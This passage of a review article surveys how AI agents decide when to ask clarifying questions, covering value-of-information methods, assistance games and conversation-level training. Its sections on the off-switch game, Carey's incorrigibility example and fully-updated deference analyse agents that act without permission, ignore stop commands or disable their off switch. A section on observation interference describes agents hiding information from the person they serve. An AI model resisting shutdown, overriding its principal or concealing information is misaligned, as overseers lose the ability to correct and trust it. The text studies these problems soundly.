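| Whether the space is for photographs or videos | 50% / 50% | Ask | Act, since the next step is the same | Act, since the answer is worth 0 |
| Whether to archive or delete | 70% / 30% | Ask | Ask | Ask, since the answer is worth 1.2 |
| Whether a lawsuit needs the reports | 98% / 2% | Delete | Delete | Ask, since the answer is worth 3.9 |

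With the calibrated set, the agent doesn't ask the pointless question about photographs, because the set lists actions, not intents. In the lawsuit case, however, the agent deletes the files despite a 2% chance of disaster, whether it uses the calibrated set or the uncertainty threshold. A designer could demand 99.9% certainty for anything involving lawyers, but would then be estimating the stakes by hand. Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is implicitly assuming a set of utilities.

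Rewarding information alone can still work well when the developer controls what counts as information. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the probability the model gave to the user's true goal. Across five agents, the success rate was 3.7% higher than without clarification, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. In one comparison, the trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, while the same model before training asked 4.2 with no benefit. The true goals came from the benchmark's task descriptions, so they contained little irrelevant information, unlike a principal's full set of preferences.

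### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that keeps a list of candidate intents, applies value of information to open-ended conversation. One question that they quote asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played the part in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake, so the right answer depends on which film the user means. At each turn, REVOIR takes these steps:

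1. It updates its weighted list of five candidate intents, such as "the user means the 1947 film".
2. It drafts an answer based on these weights and scores the draft against each candidate intent. The weighted average of the scores is the expected value of answering now.
3. It proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply that a user with each candidate intent would give, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
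4. It subtracts the costs, and asks the best question only if asking then scores higher than answering now.

If the user can correct the answer, step 2 has another term. REVOIR simulates the corrections it might receive and adds what it could gain by answering again, so a wrong first answer can still have some value. To save computation, it estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight. For two candidate films weighted 0.6 and 0.4, that would be 40%.

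The value of a clarifying question depends on the drafted answer. If REVOIR names only Gwenn, it has a 40% chance of answering about the wrong film, so asking which film the user means is worth a lot. If it names both actors and both films, most users get what they need and asking adds little.

In the main experiments, the penalty for asking depends on the length of each message. The rule is lenient on interruptions, since a question of up to 100 words and a reply of up to 50 carry no penalty and only longer messages are penalized. With short questions, REVOIR therefore stops asking mostly because it no longer expects a better answer.

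### Fewer questions for similar answers

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first compared REVOIR with other methods on CondAmbigQA, the collection of ambiguous questions. One alternative was the same system with information gain in place of value of information. Another was ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to reason in writing before each action, with no explicit belief or costs. A language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that they tested in the most detail, the results were:

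| Method | Questions, if the answer is final | Correctness | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, largest word allowance | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 + 1.7 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 + 1.3 | 0.564 |
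| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 + 1.3 | 0.562 |

The differences in correctness are small. An agent that saw the correct answer and put it in its own words scored only 0.619, so the useful range of scores is narrow, and REVOIR covered a little under half of it. Sampling ReAct 20 times and picking the best response scored 0.564 on the final answer, slightly better than REVOIR, but used more than three times as much text as REVOIR did in the setting where it used the most. REVOIR's clearer advantage is that it burdens the user less while giving answers of about the same quality.

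It also adapted best when the user was ready to correct mistakes. With the largest word allowance, it went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, while the total of questions and corrections rose for the other methods. The agent with an uncertainty threshold more than doubled the number of questions it asked.

With GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, REVOIR gave better answers than every version of ReAct when the answer was final. Information gain and the uncertainty threshold came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. But when Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned more than minimally and answered directly, it beat all the methods that asked questions, because it tended to list the answer for every plausible meaning. For the Santa question, it named actors from five versions of the story. The grader didn't penalise long answers,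 but someone who wanted one name might prefer a shorter one.

The researchers also tested an inattentive simulated user, a fifth of whose replies were dismissals such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still gave the most correct answers when the dismissals were final. ReAct's answers got noticeably worse as dismissals became more frequent.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

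Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether more reasoning helps ReAct agents notice ambiguity by running GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Correctness rose only a little and not consistently, and the model asked for very few clarifications above the "low" setting. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether they have understood the question.

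The experiment covered small and inexpensive models, so it doesn't establish how the largest ones behave. It also doesn't show that asking less was always wrong. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking when it expected the user to correct it, which is partly what the theory recommends. But REVOIR, using the same models with little or no reasoning, produced better answers than the other methods that could ask, so their extra reasoning did not make up for the missing comparison between asking and acting.

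### Cooking breakfast for a stranger

A household assistant has a harder version of the problem because it must discover many preferences at once. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that prepare meals in a simulated home for people with hidden preferences. An agent told to make an omelette, for example, may not know that the person wants non-dairy milk or likes drinks served first. The agent's score is the percentage of the person's preferences that it satisfies.

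Patel and colleagues found that existing language models asked too few questions and didn't follow the answers well. Their method, Reflection-DPO, trains a "student" model to copy a "teacher" model that is given the person's preferences. The student also learns to ask a question when the answer would help it predict what the teacher would do. The trained model did 6.1% better with unfamiliar people than a model that reasoned step by step without this training.

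Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on the same test without training it. These are the results for people whose preferences were new to every method:

| Method | Questions per task | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO (trained) | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Always ask | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, without examples | 2.2 | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 2.0 | 56.0% |
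| Agent that sees the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

REVOIR reached 58.8% when the examples included the person it was cooking for. Its results ranged from 56% to 59%, compared with about 44% for Reflection-DPO, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they cooked.

Value of information explains only part of this lead. The best versions of REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the person avoids dairy. Other versions used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but kept a short list of complete preference profiles, as REVOIR does for ambiguous questions. Without examples, those versions satisfied only 33–36% of unfamiliar people's preferences, no better than ReAct. An agent with inaccurate beliefs about what a person wants will also misjudge the value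 of a question. The agent that always asked used more than 22 questions and still did worse than one that asked two and had a better idea of what people tend to want for breakfast.

Training did not carry over easily to the other task either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO to ambiguous questions, but it scored about 0.45 when its answer was final, worse than the same model untrained and asking no questions. They suspect the training rewarded questions that made one reference answer more likely, whether or not they improved the final answer.

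### An animal game and a diagnosis

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes directly by having an agent play two guessing games with yes-or-no questions. Correctly identifying an animal from a list of 100 was worth 1, and correctly diagnosing a patient with one of 15 conditions was worth 10. The paper also tested the agent on choosing flights and on shopping with incomplete instructions. The agent asked a language model for the probabilities directly, simulated the possible replies, and subtracted a fixed penalty for each question.

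Two agents played a pair of games in which each question carried a penalty of 0.05. One used value of information to decide whether to ask another question, and the other asked until it was 90% confident. In the animal-guessing game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident, and correctly guessed "alpaca". The threshold agent went on to question 17 and made the same guess. In the patient-diagnosis game, the threshold agent stopped at question nine, when it was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome, which was wrong. The value-of-information agent continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation.

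Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each task and cost. This table shows the method's total score on the two guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cost of a question rises.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
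| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost, the best policy was to ask nothing, and the agent did worse than if it had followed that policy. This shouldn't happen on average when an agent's probabilities are accurate, because it would ask only when it expected the answer to be worth the cost. The agent must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where a wrong estimate matters ten times as much.

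### What the calculation leaves out

Both systems look only one question ahead, which can make them stop asking too soon. Suppose deleting the reports is worth 20 if the principal wants them gone and has also kept copies elsewhere, and −40 otherwise, while archiving is always worth 5. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being true, the agent should archive. A "yes" to either question alone still leaves a 50% chance that deleting is a mistake, so the agent would archive anyway, and asking just that question is worth nothing. Asking both is worth 3.75, because two "yes" answers would justify deleting, but an agent that looks only one question ahead misses this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for efficient ways to plan over several questions.

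Someone also has to supply the costs and utilities. In the original folder example, the decision changes when the cost of asking rises from 1 to 2. With the cost still at 2, it changes back if archiving by mistake is worth 3 instead of 6, because the answer is then worth 2.1. The agent doesn't fully know how much its principal minds a mistake, so the calculation depends on guesses about what it is supposed to clarify. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, however many the agent has already asked, and describe this as a simplification that studies of real users should refine.

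No real users took part in the conversations in either study, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. Most of the disagreement came from the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, 10 of which the readers would have accepted. If real users are this lenient, they will correct an agent less often than REVOIR predicts, and will sometimes let it continue with a wrong idea of what they meant.

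## Learn by working alongside the person: assistance games

Most of the agents described so far learn what the principal wants by asking questions, but people also reveal it through their behaviour. While the agent is working out what "clear out" means, the principal may drag three reports into an archive, or reach for the stop button as soon as the agent selects a file to delete. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues model this as an assistance game, in which the agent stays uncertain about the shared goal and clarifying questions are one source of evidence among several.

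In 2014, Fern and colleagues described an early version of the game that treated the person as part of the agent's environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a full player who can choose actions to teach the agent.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two problems with it. A robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The method also assumes that the person does the task efficiently while the robot watches. Someone who makes coffee as fast as possible won't show the robot where the spare beans are, and a robot that only watches can't ask what the steam button does.

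### How the game works

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set of possible situations, called states, such as where each report is stored
- a set of actions for the person and another for the agent
- a rule for how the state changes after each pair of actions
- a set of possible preferences θ, of which the person knows the true one
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the agent's action a_R and the preferences
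- a starting belief over states and preferences, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. They try to maximise the expected total reward:

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

where t numbers the steps. Nothing in the formula rewards teaching or asking. The players do these things only when they lead to a better result later.

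Games in which several players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a simpler problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision maker chooses a series of actions without seeing the whole state. The only private information is the person's preferences, θ, so the number of hidden states is the number of ordinary states multiplied by the number of possible preferences. They also proved that the players can play optimally using only the current state and the agent's belief about θ.

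This reduction assumes that a coordinator can give both players their strategies in advance, but nobody can program the principal. Developers therefore usually fix a model of the person, which gives the probability of each action the person might take, given the state and their preferences. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that the person then becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent has a POMDP to solve. The agent acts, watches how the person responds, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and acts again.

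A full solution to an assistance game compares every available action by its immediate reward and by what the agent could do with the information it gains from that action. REVOIR makes a similar comparison but looks only one question ahead. A full solution is far harder to compute because it looks ahead to the end of the task.

Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning, in which an agent first learns what the person wants and then acts on it. They argued that an agent that learns and acts together can work out how its actions affect what it will learn. In the old reports example, the agent could start by listing the file names, which is useful whether the principal wants the reports archived or deleted. It could wait to ask a question until the answer affects its next step, and never ask about drafts if the folder contains none. If the principal archives a few reports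 in the meantime, the agent may not need to ask at all.

### Why the person teaches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with a small game about office supplies. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. Someone working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution to this game, the person makes one of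 each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

The researchers found the same effect in simulated grid navigation, using 500 random sets of preferences. An expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstration designed to teach also visited other good spots, and the robot then chose better routes of its own.

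The agent can also act in order to learn. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which the agent unlocks doors for a person whose destination it doesn't know. If only one route is open, the person has to take it, and the agent learns little. By changing which doors are open, the agent can narrow down the destination from how the person's route changes. In the paper's simulations, agents that chose layouts this way estimated the reward much better than agents that watched the person in a fixed maze.

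Agents can learn such behaviour without anyone programming it. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) trained a principal and an assistant on their joint reward in a game of collecting objects. Only the principal knew which kind of object was worth +1 and which −1. The assistant learned to watch the principal and then collect the right objects, and when the players lost points for moving, it scored more than the principal. A further experiment limited what the assistant could see, to test whether it would move to get the information it needed. The pair still scored 4.7 points on average, of which the assistant contributed 1.9.

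### One block as a signal

An agent that expects its principal to teach can learn more from the same action. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks on the side, while shape B needs one on the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

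Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that the person wants shape A, and the person places a block on the side. A literal robot, which expects the person to act as if they were alone, reasons that someone who wants shape A always does this and someone who wants shape B does it half the time. Its belief in shape A rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

The robot still considers shape B more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, shape A would already have been impossible. Whenever the robot initially assigns shape A a probability below one third, a person who wants that shape cannot get it.

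Lazarski and Fisac's robot reasons one step further. A person who wanted shape B could have made that clear with no extra effort by placing the block on top, so when the person places it on the side, the robot infers that they want shape A and completes it. The researchers proved that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game when each goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort. Their algorithm also checks whether a game meets these conditions, and takes about as long as planning for a known goal.

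The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how the robot will interpret each move. Someone who wants shape B but isn't thinking about signals might well place the block on the side, and the robot would then confidently build shape A, whereas the literal robot in the example would have built shape B. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the concern that this kind of reasoning depends on whether people really teach, but reply that it gives people more control over the result, which is true for people who know the convention. The researchers tested the method only in simulation and leave games in which one action fits several goals to future work.

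### The off-switch game

Pressing a stop button is also evidence of what a person wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to let a person stop it. In their game, the agent can take an action immediately, drop it, or propose it and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the agent off. Dropping the action and being switched off are both worth 0.

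Suppose the action is worth +5 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 on average, so the agent would do better not to act, which is worth 0. If it instead waits and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. The agent therefore gains 3 points by leaving the off switch alone, and this gain is the value of the information in the person's decision.

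Now suppose the agent is 95% sure that the action is good. Acting immediately is worth 4.25. Waiting for a reliable person is worth 4.75, which is still better. But if the person decides wrongly 20% of the time, they will stop many good actions and allow a few bad ones, and waiting is worth only

0.95 × 0.8 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.7

The agent therefore does better by acting without permission.

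| Chance that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act immediately | Drop the action | Let the person decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 60% | 20% | −1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.75 |
| 95% | 20% | 4.25 | 0 | 3.7 |

At 60% confidence, the agent should defer to anyone who errs less than about 43% of the time, but at 95% confidence it should defer only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time.

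Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains whenever it considers both a good and a bad result possible. They also studied people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

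Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The incentive grows with the agent's uncertainty, as long as the person's choices track the action's value, and shrinks as the agent's opinion about the action gets stronger.

Sometimes the agent should not defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises their analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and reduces the agent's choice to five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an agent facing a person of limited rationality will keep its off switch only if it is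 uncertain about what the person wants.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, because it ignored good evidence about what people wanted. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten or twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. They share a reward of +1 for each step towards the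 finished house and −1 for each step away from it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried training the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it receives. This barely worked, because the untrained assistant placed most blocks wrongly and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from working in order to do the work itself.

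Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go with Monte Carlo tree search, the planning technique that Wang and colleagues used to choose questions. The search has to know what will happen after each move and how much reward it will bring. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

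- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions is
- how much reward the players can expect from here on
- which type of block probably belongs at each position in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

The last two let the search simulate the future. During training, the assistant plays many games with a simulated person, using the search to choose its actions. The network then learns to imitate those choices and to predict the rewards, the person's actions and the true plan. The cycle repeats with the improved network. The finished assistant performed just as well without the search, which was needed only for training.

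The simulated person also had to behave like a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player's help, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise, piKL, combined imitation with planning. It finished 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when working with other simulated people.

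The table shows results for houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The comparison with PPO used a simulated person based on imitation, and the comparison with other training methods used piKL. "Pretrained" means trained to predict a builder's next action. "Fine-tuned" means trained further to imitate the experienced helper.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
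|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Imitation | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| piKL | Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times in a random order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed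 participants. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The study gives good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal from what people do, but the fine-tuned assistant was a fairly weak baseline because it had only about nine sessions of expert help to imitate. The researchers also didn't compare against reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly, because they found that method hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft.

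The players in this game can't talk, so the experiment couldn't test whether the assistant would ask clarifying questions. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language models by treating each chat message as an action and a written description of the user's task as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. They expect an assistant trained this way to ask questions, because asking early could raise its final score.

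### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a guarantee for a simpler game that a person and an assistant play many times. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no common language, so they must learn what each action means.

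The number of possible strategy pairs grows quickly. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found algorithms that avoid searching through them all. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

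The total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions will map to the assistant's strategies, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 without the agreement and 0.01 with it.

The guarantee requires the person to follow the algorithm too, and the assistant to see the reward after every round. Real principals rarely score each thing an agent does. The person's preferences may vary from round to round, but the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that change in response to the assistant.

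### When the agent's assumptions are wrong

What an agent learns in an assistance game depends on its starting belief, its reward function and its model of the person. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove the agent's reason to obey a stop command.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so that the agent scores the −50 outcome as +54. A faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever the person says, because it expects at least 2 from it in either case. The person can press the stop button, but the agent has no reason to comply. The disaster happens 5% of the time, which loses the person 2.5 points on average. The most they can gain from any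 game is 2 points, so they would be better off without the agent.

If the developers instead build the agent so that it always shuts down on command, the person can earn 0.9 points on average. This works only if the agent can't avoid situations where the button works. Offering the agent a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because even a correctly programmed agent then shuts down and does nothing useful. Carey concludes that a stop command should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the agent's whole system of beliefs.

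Supporters of assistance games can reply that Carey's agent is too certain, since it assigns zero probability to an error in its reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Carey answers that no agent can reason about every possible world and set of values, so developers will have to use shortcuts, which may have errors of their own. Developers could use the agent's uncertainty to handle ordinary misunderstandings and a built-in stop command to handle programming errors.

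A related objection is called fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to Russell's group at Berkeley. An agent defers because the person knows something it doesn't. But if it can learn the same thing by watching the person, it will eventually have nothing more to learn from being stopped, and so no reason to let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised part of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal, and they note that an agent with other sources might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

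Defenders reply that an agent that has learned correctly from all the evidence knows what the person wants, so deferring would only mean acting on the person's mistakes. The objection matters when the agent has learned the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It has reason to ask people about colours, but not to let them stop it from making paperclips. Both sides therefore need to know whether developers can design a starting belief and a way of learning that lead to the right goal. If so, the agent has less and less need to defer; otherwise, developers will want an off switch that works even when the agent disagrees.

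Even an accurate list of possible goals doesn't help an agent that misunderstands how people behave. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied people who learn what they like by trying things. An agent that assumes such a person already knows their preferences will mistake their experiments for settled choices, and its help can leave them worse off than no help.

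An agent can avoid these errors by not guessing the goal. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes agents that try to increase a person's influence over what happens next. Such an agent might move all the old reports to an archive, where the principal could still restore or delete them. This is a sensible default, but a principal who wanted the reports gone would still have to delete them.

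### Agents that hide information

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the agent's reward depends on the person's true goal and not on their approval. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Scott Emmons and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with the same goal as the person may still have a reason to control what that person sees.

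Suppose an agent is trying to learn which of two brands of coffee its principal prefers. One costs $2 less, and the principal always buys the cheaper one when the prices are visible, so the agent learns nothing about their taste. If it hides the prices once, the choice reveals which coffee they like better, and the agent can use that knowledge for years whenever the prices are equal. The principal loses at most $2 and gets better coffee later, but most people would object to an agent that hid prices from them.

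Emmons and colleagues proved that an agent may need to interfere in this way when the person considers only the immediate result of each decision. This reason disappears if the person can tell the agent what they prefer, so in the coffee example the agent could ask. The researchers also proved that interference can be part of the best joint strategy even when the person acts optimally, and that a person's random errors can give the agent a further reason for it. A shared goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will be open with its principal, and a developer who wants openness may have to require it separately.

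### Several principals

An agent that serves a family or an office has several principals, who may want different things. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out that the game is then no longer fully cooperative. The agent tries to do what is best for the group, but each person pursues their own interests and so may have a reason to mislead it.

For example, two colleagues share an office whose temperature the agent controls. One prefers 19°C and the other 23°C, and the agent sets the average of what they tell it. If both are honest, it sets 21°C. If the second colleague claims to want 27°C while the first is honest, it sets 23°C, which is the second colleague's real preference.

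Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem from voting theory to show how general the problem is. When the demonstration itself matters much less to people than what the agent does afterwards, the only deterministic rules that give everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do are those that allow just two outcomes or let one person decide. They also simulated two people guiding a robot on a grid. Honesty worked best for the second person when the two had similar preferences, but a misleading demonstration worked better when their preferences were very different.

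Their partial remedy is to make people live with what they demonstrate. If the second colleague had to show their preference by setting the thermostat and working in the room for a day, they would have to sweat all day to claim they wanted 27°C. Fickinger and colleagues showed that having to live with the result reduces the incentive to mislead. Answering a clarifying question doesn't have this effect, since typing "27" is as easy as typing "23". An agent with several principals may therefore learn more from what they do than from what they tell it.

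## Train models to ask by rewarding whole conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested that a language model could play an assistance game in which every chat message is a move. Several groups already train language models in roughly this way. They want the model to learn to ask during training, so that it doesn't need a separate calculation at each turn, such as the 25 replies that REVOIR simulates before it decides whether to ask. The trained model just writes its next message, which may be a question or an answer. Deng and colleagues, who trained their clarifying model with an information-gain reward, call this approach amortised because the developer searches for good questions once, during training.

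Whether a model asks before answering depends on what its developer rewards. Supporters of rewarding whole conversations think the usual training for chat assistants rewards answering too soon.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several next replies. A clarifying question looks incomplete beside a full answer, and raters never see how the conversation would have continued after either one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite a 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which this kind of training was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

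Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, a good result is worth 1, and a question takes up some of the principal's time, worth 0.1. A rater who considers only the next reply would give a guess 0.5 on average and a question 0, because the question hasn't produced a result. Over the whole conversation, the question is worth 0.9. The guess is worth 1 − 0.5c, where c is the value of the time and effort the principal needs to notice and correct a mistake, so guessing is better than asking whenever c is below 0.2. Rewarding whole conversations therefore encourages questions only when mistakes would take enough time and effort to fix.

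*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user never requested. The other asks which method the user prefers and how to handle errors. A language model rated the code as more helpful. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the score included the next two or three exchanges, the question scored far higher than the code.

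### Keeping the questions that lead to good answers

STaR-GATE was an early recipe. Andukuri and colleagues used it to train Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads an everyday task, such as recommending a wine to go with steak, together with the profile of an invented person. It writes an ideal answer for that person.
2. Mistral sees only the task. It holds ten conversations with a simulated user who has the profile, asking up to three questions in each.
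3. The researchers measure how probable the original Mistral model finds the ideal answer after each conversation, and keep the conversation that makes it most probable.
4. They train the original model on the questions in the conversations they kept, and on the answers that the current model gives afterwards.
5. They repeat the process with the improved model.

After two rounds, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Step 4 had to include answers, because a model that trains only on questions can forget how to answer and just keep asking. When GPT-4's ideal answers replaced the model's own, the model started making things up.

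The method teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask, because every training conversation ran for a preset number of exchanges. It also rewards questions for making one particular answer more likely. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suspected the same weakness in Reflection-DPO when it did worse than REVOIR.
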